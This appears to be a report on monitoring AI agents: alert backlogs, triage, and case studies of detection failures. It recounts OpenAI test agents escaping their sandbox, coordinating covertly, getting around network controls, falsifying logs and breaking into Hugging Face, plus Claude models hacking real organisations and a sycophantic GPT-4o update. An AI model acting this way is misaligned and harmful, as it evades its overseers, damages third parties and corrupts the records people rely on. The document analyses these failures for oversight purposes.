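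The monitor with a tenfold lower false positive rate normally produces 109 alerts a day. If five times as many arrive on a bad day, 245 will still be unread when it ends, and the reviewers will clear them in about 20 hours. The operator can therefore promise to read every alert within 30 hours if people work every day. If they work only on weekdays, an alert created at 6 pm on Friday will wait 63 hours until 9 am on Monday, even if no other alerts are waiting.

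Reviewing alerts sooner does not always help much. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues recount, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but stopping the run took another 2.5 hours.

An operator that cannot reduce its false alarms can work out how many reviewers it needs. Reading 1,009 alerts a day at 60 each takes at least 17 people, but a team with almost no spare capacity can still fall behind when several alerts arrive together. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses a standard formula for this:

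average wait = chance that a new alert has to wait ÷ (reading capacity − arrival rate)

If the alerts arrive at random during an eight-hour working day, the formula gives an average wait of about 41 minutes with 17 reviewers and about five minutes with 18. With 16, the backlog grows without limit. Waits for an AI system's alerts would probably be longer than these estimates, because one fault can trigger many alerts at once.

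*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and tracking how long alerts have been waiting. If the load exceeds the limit, the operator should slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Pausing an agent reduces new alerts and also stops any harm the agent is doing.

Some harm happens too quickly for alerts to wait in a queue. If an error spreads between agents and doubles every six hours, it will be 32 times larger after a 30-hour wait. An agent that deletes files may finish before anyone opens the alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for such cases. When it detects an AI model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

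Automatic blocking still needs a low false positive rate. At the precision in the original example, it would stop about 111 harmless sessions for every real failure. That may be acceptable for internal tests, which can be rerun, but much less so for customer sessions.

### Ranked, clustered and duplicate alerts

Many monitors give each alert a score, so reviewers can start with the highest. If eight of the nine real alerts are among the 300 highest scores, reviewers who read those 300 will find eight failures, compared with an average of 2.7 if they chose 300 at random. Wider coverage can then help even when there are more alerts than reviewers can read, because they will read new high-scoring failures in place of low-scoring false alarms.

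Reading the 300 highest scores amounts to changing the threshold every day to match the staff available. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a method that automates a similar adjustment by loosening its accuracy guarantee when reviewers have less capacity.

Ranking works less well when the scores come from different monitors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day and went back to inspecting the data by hand. One difficulty was the lack of a standard way to compare the importance of alerts from millions of separate data streams. With ranking, reviewers may also never see a kind of failure that always scores low, whereas choosing alerts at random gave each real one a 30% chance of being read.

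Failures that share a cause are easier to find. If all nine real alerts come from one bug, and reading any of them would reveal it, reading alerts at random has about a 96% chance of finding the bug. But a monitor that can't recognise the bug may miss every failure the bug causes. A monitor with 90% recall could catch nine in ten failures of every kind, or it could catch every failure of nine kinds and none of a tenth.

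A cluster of alerts can also delay review of everything else in the queue. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 alerts from one incident would take years to clear at 50 a week, though they acknowledge that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. Reviewers would probably detect that incident much sooner, since a few alerts may be enough to reveal it. The greater danger is that an unrelated failure goes unnoticed while its alert waits behind the other 5,000.

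Repeated alerts about the same session can also be evidence of a real failure. If a second, independent check with the same recall and false positive rate also flags the session, the chance that the failure is real rises from 0.9% to about 89%. In practice the increase is usually smaller, because the harmless feature that triggered a false first alert may well trigger the second. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting for confirmation makes sense only if the harm grows slowly, and it will miss a failure that triggers only one alert.

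Merging duplicate alerts reduces the reading without adding delay. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* cites a survey in which 64% of security alerts were redundant. Removing the same share here would cut 1,009 alerts a day to about 363, but the backlog would still grow by 63 a day. The operator has to define a duplicate carefully, or the software may merge a real failure with a familiar false alarm.

### Using AI to triage alerts

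The operator could have another AI model read every alert and pass on only those that seem real. Suppose this triage model passes on 95% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. Reviewers then receive about 109 alerts a day, 8.6 of them real, and can read them all. The chance of detection rises from 27% to about 86%.

The improvement depends on the triage model, which now dismisses about 900 alerts a day. Any real failures among them go unreviewed, and adding reviewers won't help if they see only what the model passes on. The 95% figure also has to be measured on failures that the first monitor flags in live use. But triage doesn't need to be very accurate to beat reading alerts at random. A model that passed on only half of the real alerts would let reviewers find 4.5 failures a day instead of 2.7, if they could read everything it passed on.

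*Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI can also reduce the average time per task while increasing the average wait, because the wait depends on how much task times vary as well as on their average. Suppose alerts reach one reviewer at random, every ten minutes on average, and each takes exactly eight minutes to read. The average wait is 16 minutes. With AI summaries, 90% of alerts take two minutes, but the other 10% take 50 because the reviewer has to check a confusing summary against the original records. The average reading time falls to 6.8 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 40.

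Anthropic already relies heavily on AI triage. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its published reports indicate that monitors on its most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people read about 50, or one in 2,000. Fifty may not be the most that people could read. AI filters and summaries help select those transcripts, so a real failure may have a better than one in 2,000 chance of being read. The actual chance is unknown because Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

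An operator can rely less on triage by having people read a random sample of the dismissed alerts. In the example, the five reviewers have time for 191 more alerts a day, about 21% of those the model dismisses. If the model always dismissed one kind of failure, each alert about it would still have a 21% chance of reaching a person.

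## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, signal by signal

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

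OpenAI had received several warnings by then. Nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), released the same day, concentrates on what the agents did and why. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, carried out that investigation at OpenAI's offices.

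Much of the activity ran through one internal server that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they discovered they could leave each other notes on the server, and it became what both reports call a message board.

The table lists the signals and what became of each. Clock times in this section are in UTC.

| Date | Signal | What became of it | Classification |
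|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | Leaders handling the July outage do not know about the board | Probably a response failure |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about a port sweep | Responders trace it to the test and let the run continue | Response failure |
| 5 July | An alert follows a server outage | Responders find that agents have taken over the server, and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July | Detected, with a partial response failure |
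| 8 to 18 July | No alert that OpenAI has reported | Agents break into Hugging Face | Absent control for chain-of-thought monitoring; otherwise unknown |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected | Outside report, not an OpenAI control |
| 19 July | The security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping the tests the same day | Detected |
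| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies link their investigations | Result of the 19 July alert |

### The observation in late May

Agents left their first known file on the server on 20 April and their first message on 12 May. On 26 May they began using the server to reach the internet. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

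OpenAI does not say which team this was, whether a monitor had alerted the team to the agent, or whom the team told. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or the significance of agents communicating.

This is closest to a response failure, since someone at OpenAI had seen the failure. The team may have told someone who thought the behaviour harmless, or it may have had nobody obvious to tell. OpenAI's planned remedies suggest that having nobody obvious to tell at least contributed. The company is writing rules for escalating misbehaviour that employees notice, and unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the triggers. It also acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. A researcher who sees one agent leaving a note for another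 may reasonably wonder whether this is a security matter.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep inside its research environment. A port sweep searches many machines for open network connections. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They also worked out that the agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

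The control covered the research environment and raised an alert. People read the alert and found the cause, but they misjudged what they had found, which makes this a response failure rather than a detection failure.

Letting the runs continue was a misjudgement because the test depended on keeping the agents apart and confined, and the responders had evidence that day that both conditions had failed. It would be unfair to infer the misjudgement from the break-in two weeks later. A port sweep alone may not have seemed alarming, since OpenAI had asked these agents to hack software and had switched off some of their safeguards. If responders often saw such alerts and most were harmless, letting runs continue would usually have been right.

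The investigation also seems to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the package server on the evening of 26 June and created two administrator accounts there. The first discovery of an unauthorised account that OpenAI mentions was on 5 July. OpenAI reports no alert about the new accounts, so there may have been a detection gap as well as the response failure, but it is impossible to say what kind of gap.

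It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI says that on-call staff "advised" against stopping the run, but does not say whom they advised or whether they could have stopped it themselves. It plans to clarify who may pause or end such activity, which suggests that this was uncertain at the time.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package server knocked it offline. OpenAI says its monitoring systems raised an alert on 5 July, and responders then found the unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. According to its table of events, responders noticed unusual activity while restoring the service. Neither version makes clear whether the alert concerned security or just the outage.

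By then the agents had held administrator access for almost nine days. Their access seems to have been discovered only because they overloaded the server, which turned what Pandey and Singh would call a silent failure into a loud one.

OpenAI took the server down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given them administrator access. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. The earliest transcripts that METR examined from the new round of tests begin at about 21:00 on 7 July, so the repairs may have held for only about three hours of testing.

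The leaders handling this incident still did not know about the message board. This is harder to explain than their ignorance of the May observation, because on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The information had not reached the security team from a research team, and apparently it had not reached everyone who needed it within incident response either.

Rebuilding the server also cleared the board, so anyone who looked at the new server on 6 July would have found no messages, although OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage. The responders had fixed the flaw they knew about, but the people in charge did not yet understand that agents had been telling one another about such flaws.

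### The silence from 8 to 18 July

OpenAI reports no alert between the restart and 19 July, although there was plenty to detect. On 9 July, its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. On the morning of 13 July, agents regained administrator access. By the end of that day, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, and these took up over a million entries on the server.

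Chain-of-thought monitoring can be firmly classified as an absent control for this period. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI says that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. According to the technical report, the monitoring had focused on internal coding work rather than research workloads. In Bajaj's terms the blindness was incidental, because OpenAI already had monitors of this type and stored the reasoning they would have read. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in (a claim assessed in a later section).

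It is less clear whether monitors were in place in May and June. According to OpenAI's post, chain-of-thought monitors covered "many" of its largest training runs, and the message board first appeared during training. If monitors covered the training in which it appeared, they may have failed to raise an alert, or they may have produced the observation in late May. If they didn't, the control was absent there too.

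Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether, between 8 and 18 July, its other monitoring lacked controls or had controls that failed to trigger. Some evidence supports each explanation.

OpenAI's plans suggest that its monitoring coverage was patchy. It is establishing a consistent baseline of account and network monitoring across its research environments, and adding sensors to the machines themselves.

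The security tool was clearly monitoring part of the research environment, since it detected the port sweep on 27 June and unusual account activity on 19 July. The second alert concerned accounts connected with the package server, where agents had forged an administrator credential six days earlier. OpenAI has not published what the tool was supposed to cover, so it is unclear whether the tool failed to detect a forgery it should have caught. A forged credential on the server may look quite different in monitoring data from unusual requests elsewhere.

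An unreviewed alert is also possible. OpenAI describes the alerts that its staff investigated, but does not say that there were no others.

Replaying records of the incident through the security tool in use at the time could narrow this down. OpenAI has replayed them through its chain-of-thought monitors and a separate system that reviews agents' actions, but it has not reported doing so with the security tool. Narrowing this down would also require the tool's written scope, its settings on 8 July, and the log of every alert it produced.

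The theft of the security tool's credentials cannot explain the 11 days of silence before the tool raised its alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that the agents read these credentials, which could suggest that they tampered with the monitor. However, OpenAI's timeline puts this at 14:43 on 19 July, more than two and a half hours after the alert.

The agents may have avoided detection in other ways. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but its investigators did not have time to read much of their final analysis on this subject.

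METR also looked for agents that tried to warn a person. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, it found between three and six that considered doing so, but none that warned anyone. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

### How OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted data from its servers. The attack was already fading because many agents had stopped at the same time early on 12 July. METR suspects that an external process killed them but could not identify it. OpenAI has not suggested that anyone stopped them because of the attack.

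Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI's records showed that an agent had searched Hugging Face for a test file on 13 May, and that others had written to the site with exposed credentials on 26 May. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the later break-in. But someone who knew that agents had been getting out to the site might have asked on 17 July whether OpenAI's agents were involved.

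Hugging Face may also have had a clue. Its investigators found the address of OpenAI's package server, but OpenAI does not say when, or whether the companies discussed the address in their first exchange.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover its role in the incident came at 12:03 on 19 July. The agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems, and the security tool detected unusual account activity there. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

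Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of an underlying machine. The alert was a successful detection, but much of the harm inside OpenAI's network came after it.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. The company also recognised the outside account that the agents had used for storage.

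### How long the delays were

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first use the server to reach the internet, 26 May | Responders open a security incident, 5 July | 40 days |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Responders open a security incident, 5 July | 8 days |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Next alert that OpenAI reports, 19 July | 11.5 days |
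| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face, 11 July | The same alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its agents, 20 July | About 9 days |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 4 days |
| Alert on 19 July | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |

These figures show fairly clearly that the break-in took about nine days to detect. The detection time for the message board is harder to determine, because different parts of OpenAI recognised the problem at different times.

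The first message appeared on 12 May. An internal team saw the message board on about day 14, and on-call responders identified it on day 46. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it on day 55, when the rebuilt server came online. Responders disabled the parts of the server that the agents were using for messages on 20 July, day 69. Depending on which of these events counts as detection, OpenAI could truthfully report a time to detect of two weeks or more than two months.

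The later figure is more useful for judging whether monitoring protects anyone, because nothing changed until someone with the power to act understood the problem. The earlier figure is useful for deciding what to repair, because it shows that better monitoring alone would not have removed most of the delay.

### Whether an earlier response would have helped

OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post says "should have". The post's wording is a clearer admission of fault and better fits the evidence on the 27 June alert, because responders knew that day that agents were communicating.

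OpenAI did not say in either wording that an earlier response would have prevented the break-in. The Next Web added that claim in its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The claim may be right, but the events of early July give some reason for doubt. OpenAI interrupted the tests on 5 July, repaired the known flaw and restarted, and agents were back on the internet within hours. A similar pause on 27 June might have had a similar result.

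Stopping the work in late May would probably have helped more than ending one test on 27 June. Training runs for the model mainly responsible for the break-in took place over May and June, while the message board and unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later found that the model had probed off-limits systems more often as one of these runs went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. By 27 June the model may already have learned the behaviour, in which case ending one test would not have removed it.

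A better diagnosis might have made the difference in June or July. If the leaders handling the outage had known about the board, they would have had reason to keep the tests closed until agents could no longer communicate, instead of reopening them once one flaw was fixed. This is speculation, but it explains why passing the information on mattered more than the pause.

### Outside criticism and the questions left open

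Pressure for an explanation began soon after the first disclosure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes OpenAI promising to publish a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

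When the report appeared, critics focused on the missed warnings. Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several of them. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) called the monitoring inadequate because it had not alerted the researchers running the test. She also noted that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents.

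These criticisms are fair, but they combine different failures. Forlini's criticism describes 8 to 18 July well, but on 27 June the monitoring worked and the failure was one of judgement. The Next Web says that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the internet, when it was one team that knew. The main lesson of the early signals is that one team can know about a problem without the company as a whole knowing.

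The prompt would help to explain why the agents misbehaved, but it matters less for explaining why nobody stopped them. For that, OpenAI would need to answer some other questions:

- Whom did the internal team tell in late May, and what happened next?
- What reasons did the on-call staff give on 27 June, and who accepted their advice?
- Did the people who approved the restart on 7 July know what responders had found ten days earlier?
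- Which controls covered the test environment between 8 and 18 July, and did any of them create an alert?

The technical report doesn't fully answer any of these questions. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, so it may publish more. Legal demands could also lead to the release of documents. According to The Next Web, Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states have asked it to preserve its records. According to the same article, it is doubtful that European reporting rules cover the model that did most of the damage, because they apply only once a model is on the market and OpenAI never released this one.

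### What METR and Redwood could check

The independent investigation does little to fill these gaps, because it had a different purpose. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the observation in late May and the alert of 19 July. Almost all of their data dated from 7 July onwards.

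The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the investigation period, but its terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. Its account of the outage and restart relies largely on what OpenAI told it. METR saw one transcript from 26 June in which an agent discovers a message board already in use. This supports OpenAI's statement that the board existed before the port-sweep alert, but does not show how staff responded.

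OpenAI could also redact any information that was not public. METR says that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

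The access was still valuable, and it improved as the work went on. The investigators had originally planned to stay two days. They then had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated held around 30% of the relevant agent activity. After the third visit they had about 1,300, which METR estimates covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. If the investigators had finished on schedule, they would have had a much poorer view of the attack.

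The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR reports that the model made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators found no case of it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

The two reports also appear to conflict on whether the records are reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, all apparently in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Both statements could be true if METR was reading different logs, but neither report establishes whether it was. This uncertainty affects any replay test of the incident, because a monitor can assess only the actions in its records.

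### What one company's account can show

OpenAI decided which signals to include in its report, and it had an interest in how they looked. Its admissions are still fairly credible, because the May observation and the decision of 27 June both reflect badly on the company and outsiders would have struggled to discover either. Claims in its favour, such as how well its newer safeguards would have performed, call for more caution, as do the subjects it leaves out.

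In this incident, a control raised an alert and competent people traced it to its source, but the activity continued. The developer also had working chain-of-thought monitors but did not use them in a test in which it had deliberately reduced other safeguards. One case is enough to show that a sophisticated AI company can make these mistakes.

This case cannot show how common such mistakes are, or whether response failures usually do more harm than missing controls. It also cannot show how good OpenAI's responders normally are, because the report describes only the warnings that turned out to matter. OpenAI has not said how many port-sweep alerts its responders handled in June, or how many of those they were right to dismiss.

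## Other documented failures, sorted by kind of gap

OpenAI's July 2026 incident is unusually well documented, but other organisations have also published enough about their failures, or given investigators enough, to show roughly where the signal stopped. The table lists eight cases. The two oldest did not involve AI models, but officials with legal powers examined them more closely than outsiders have examined most AI failures.

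| Case | Began | Recognised | Recognised by | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | OpenAI, amid users' complaints | Absent control before release |
| Claude models break into real organisations during tests | January 2026 | 24 July and August 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Probably absent control |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Anthropic | Probably absent control |
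| Three faults in running Claude | 5 to 26 August 2025 | Late August to September 2025 | Users, then Anthropic | Mostly failed to fire |
| Equifax data breach | 13 May 2017 | 29 July 2017 | Equifax | Failed to fire |
| Knight Capital trading loss | 1 August 2012, with warnings from 8:01 am | After 9:30 am that day | Knight | Unreviewed alert or absent control |
| Raine v. OpenAI | December 2024, as alleged | After 11 April 2025 | The user's parents | Disputed |
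| Tumbler Ridge attacker's account | Not public | June 2025 | OpenAI | Response failure |

### Absent control

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, overly flattering. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the episode, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

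According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they knew the model was misbehaving. They changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's measurements or users' complaints convinced them.

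Three days is fairly quick, but the gap came earlier, in the checks before release. OpenAI tested the model's ability, chat performance and safety, had expert testers try it, and ran a trial with a small number of users, but it had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not part of the release process. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness was incidental.

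The trial with users was poorly suited to detecting this failure, although it appeared to cover it. OpenAI judged the new version partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had also added such ratings to the model's training. The trial therefore partly measured the same approval that OpenAI had trained the model to win. A larger trial would probably have produced the same reassuring result with greater statistical confidence.

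Some of the expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI released the model anyway because users in the trial liked it. This resembles a response failure only in that OpenAI overruled people who had noticed something. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement.

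The failures Anthropic disclosed in 2026 went unnoticed for much longer. They occurred during tests of hacking ability, in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has to break into a simulated target. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that three of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, and that the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

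OpenAI's announcement of its own incident prompted Anthropic to start reviewing old transcripts two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic had identified all three cases by the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

The search succeeded in a day, which suggests that the necessary telemetry was already in storage. Anthropic lacked a routine check of that data. The company lists the controls that might have helped: testing every route to the internet before a run, monitoring the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Anthropic wrote in August that its work on monitoring internal agents had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts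 afterwards.

That sample makes the classification less certain. The four incidents involved seven test runs. The control was absent for those runs if the automated reviews examined none of the seven, but it failed to fire if they examined one and passed it. The first explanation is more likely unless the sample was large. A reviewer that read a random 5% of runs would have had only about a 30% chance of seeing any of the seven.

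In a letter of 2 September, US Representative Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone there, or at Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had seen unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July. He had already asked this in August, and complained that Anthropic's reply did not address it. He also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs, and whose job it was to review them. If someone had seen the traffic, part of this case would be a response failure. If someone was supposed to review the logs and didn't, the classification would depend on whether the logs had produced an alert.

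A live monitor would have had plenty of time to act, because the runs each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The January run also contained a signal that had little to do with hacking. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model accidentally made its intended target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the test setup kept it from stopping, so it continued until it had used up its computing budget. A simple check for runs in which the model keeps trying to quit might have led someone to open the transcript. The usefulness of that check depends on how often harmless runs show the same pattern.

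One outside control did limit the damage from an incident, but it didn't help the operator detect it sooner. During its run, the Claude Mythos 5 model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic didn't discover the incident until it searched its transcripts in July.

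Anthropic's first search also had a detection gap. It covered 141,006 runs, which an AI agent had helped to select, but left out a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across the missing transcripts, which included the January incident, in August while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those more closely. This second search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

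Finding four out of four known cases is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. A search that missed a third of such incidents would still find all four about one time in five, assuming the misses were independent. The known cases may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

Anthropic now asks outside partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that each exercise can be solved. It also asks them to run a continuous monitor that checks the model's actions against what the exercise permits and, if the model goes beyond that, alerts a person and ends the run. This last request fills the gap most directly, provided the person alerted has time to respond.

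In another Anthropic test that went wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. According to the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. They also said the website had marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it.

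The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to a statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out filling in forms, so a monitor that checked the model's actions against them might have read the false tip and still allowed it.

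The most likely explanation is that no control existed, but neither the police statement nor the press coverage establishes whether anything was monitoring these transcripts in July. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took 72 days and notification took nine, and the two delays have separate remedies. Anthropic ended the automated process and added a validation step for future tests. These changes could prevent a repeat, but it is less clear that they would help the company notice a different mistake sooner.

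A company can also be wrong on a larger scale about what it needs to monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a gap in the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Anthropic has acknowledged that its risk report of February 2026 "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". This is a clear case of an absent control, since nobody was likely to assign a check to a part of the system that the company's assessment left out. Anthropic has raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low.

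### Control that failed to fire

In August 2025, Anthropic's controls for detecting a decline in Claude's answers included benchmark tests, spot checks by engineers, and trial releases to small groups. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the systems that run Claude for its users got past all of these controls.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally inserted unlikely text, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. The third followed a software change made on 25 or 26 August and sometimes caused the system to discard the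 most probable next word.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after they had become more frequent and persistent. It reversed the second fault on 2 September and released a fix for the first on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began. Fixes for the third followed between 4 and 12 September.

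Anthropic says its tests showed nothing mainly because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault could spoil part of an answer without changing the final score.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, Claude normally answers 80% of them correctly, and the first fault sends 0.8% of the questions to the wrong servers. Even if Claude gets all of those wrong, its score falls by only about 0.6 percentage points. Chance alone typically shifts the score on a set of 500 similar questions by about 1.8 points, so a threshold low enough to catch the fault would also set off frequent false alarms. Detecting a 0.6-point drop reliably would take many thousands of questions.

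The same benchmark could have detected the fault at its peak if its questions had been routed like users' requests and the wrong servers had badly damaged the answers. Anthropic says it will now run quality tests continuously on its live production systems to catch problems like this one. This suggests that the earlier tests did not properly cover live routing, in which case the control for that fault was absent rather than broken. The verdict "failed to fire" better fits the general drop in quality, which the existing tests were meant to reveal.

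In December 2024 Anthropic noticed a problem related to the third fault and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers believed they had found the root cause, so they removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug in another company's software. With this bug, the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. A replay test would have been unreliable, because a clean result might only have meant that the bug did not appear on that attempt.

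Anthropic's staff also did not immediately connect a sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with the traffic change made that day. The company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly when users had not submitted them as feedback. Because those rules protect users, it plans to build better tools for investigating complaints instead of giving engineers access to more conversations. It has also developed a check for unexpected characters and tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones.

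The breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, involved a control that had stopped working. Attackers entered the company's systems on 13 May 2017 through a known flaw that it had not repaired, and took personal information about roughly 148 million people. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of such an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate to read encrypted traffic, but the certificate had expired, so that traffic passed through uninspected.

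The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform reported in December 2018 that Equifax staff replaced the expired certificate on 29 July 2017 and noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately. The monitor was therefore capable of detecting the attack, but had missed it because Equifax had not done a routine renewal. The device had stopped working before the attack began, though accounts differ on when. The committee says that the device had been inactive for 19 months, whereas the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, says that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach.

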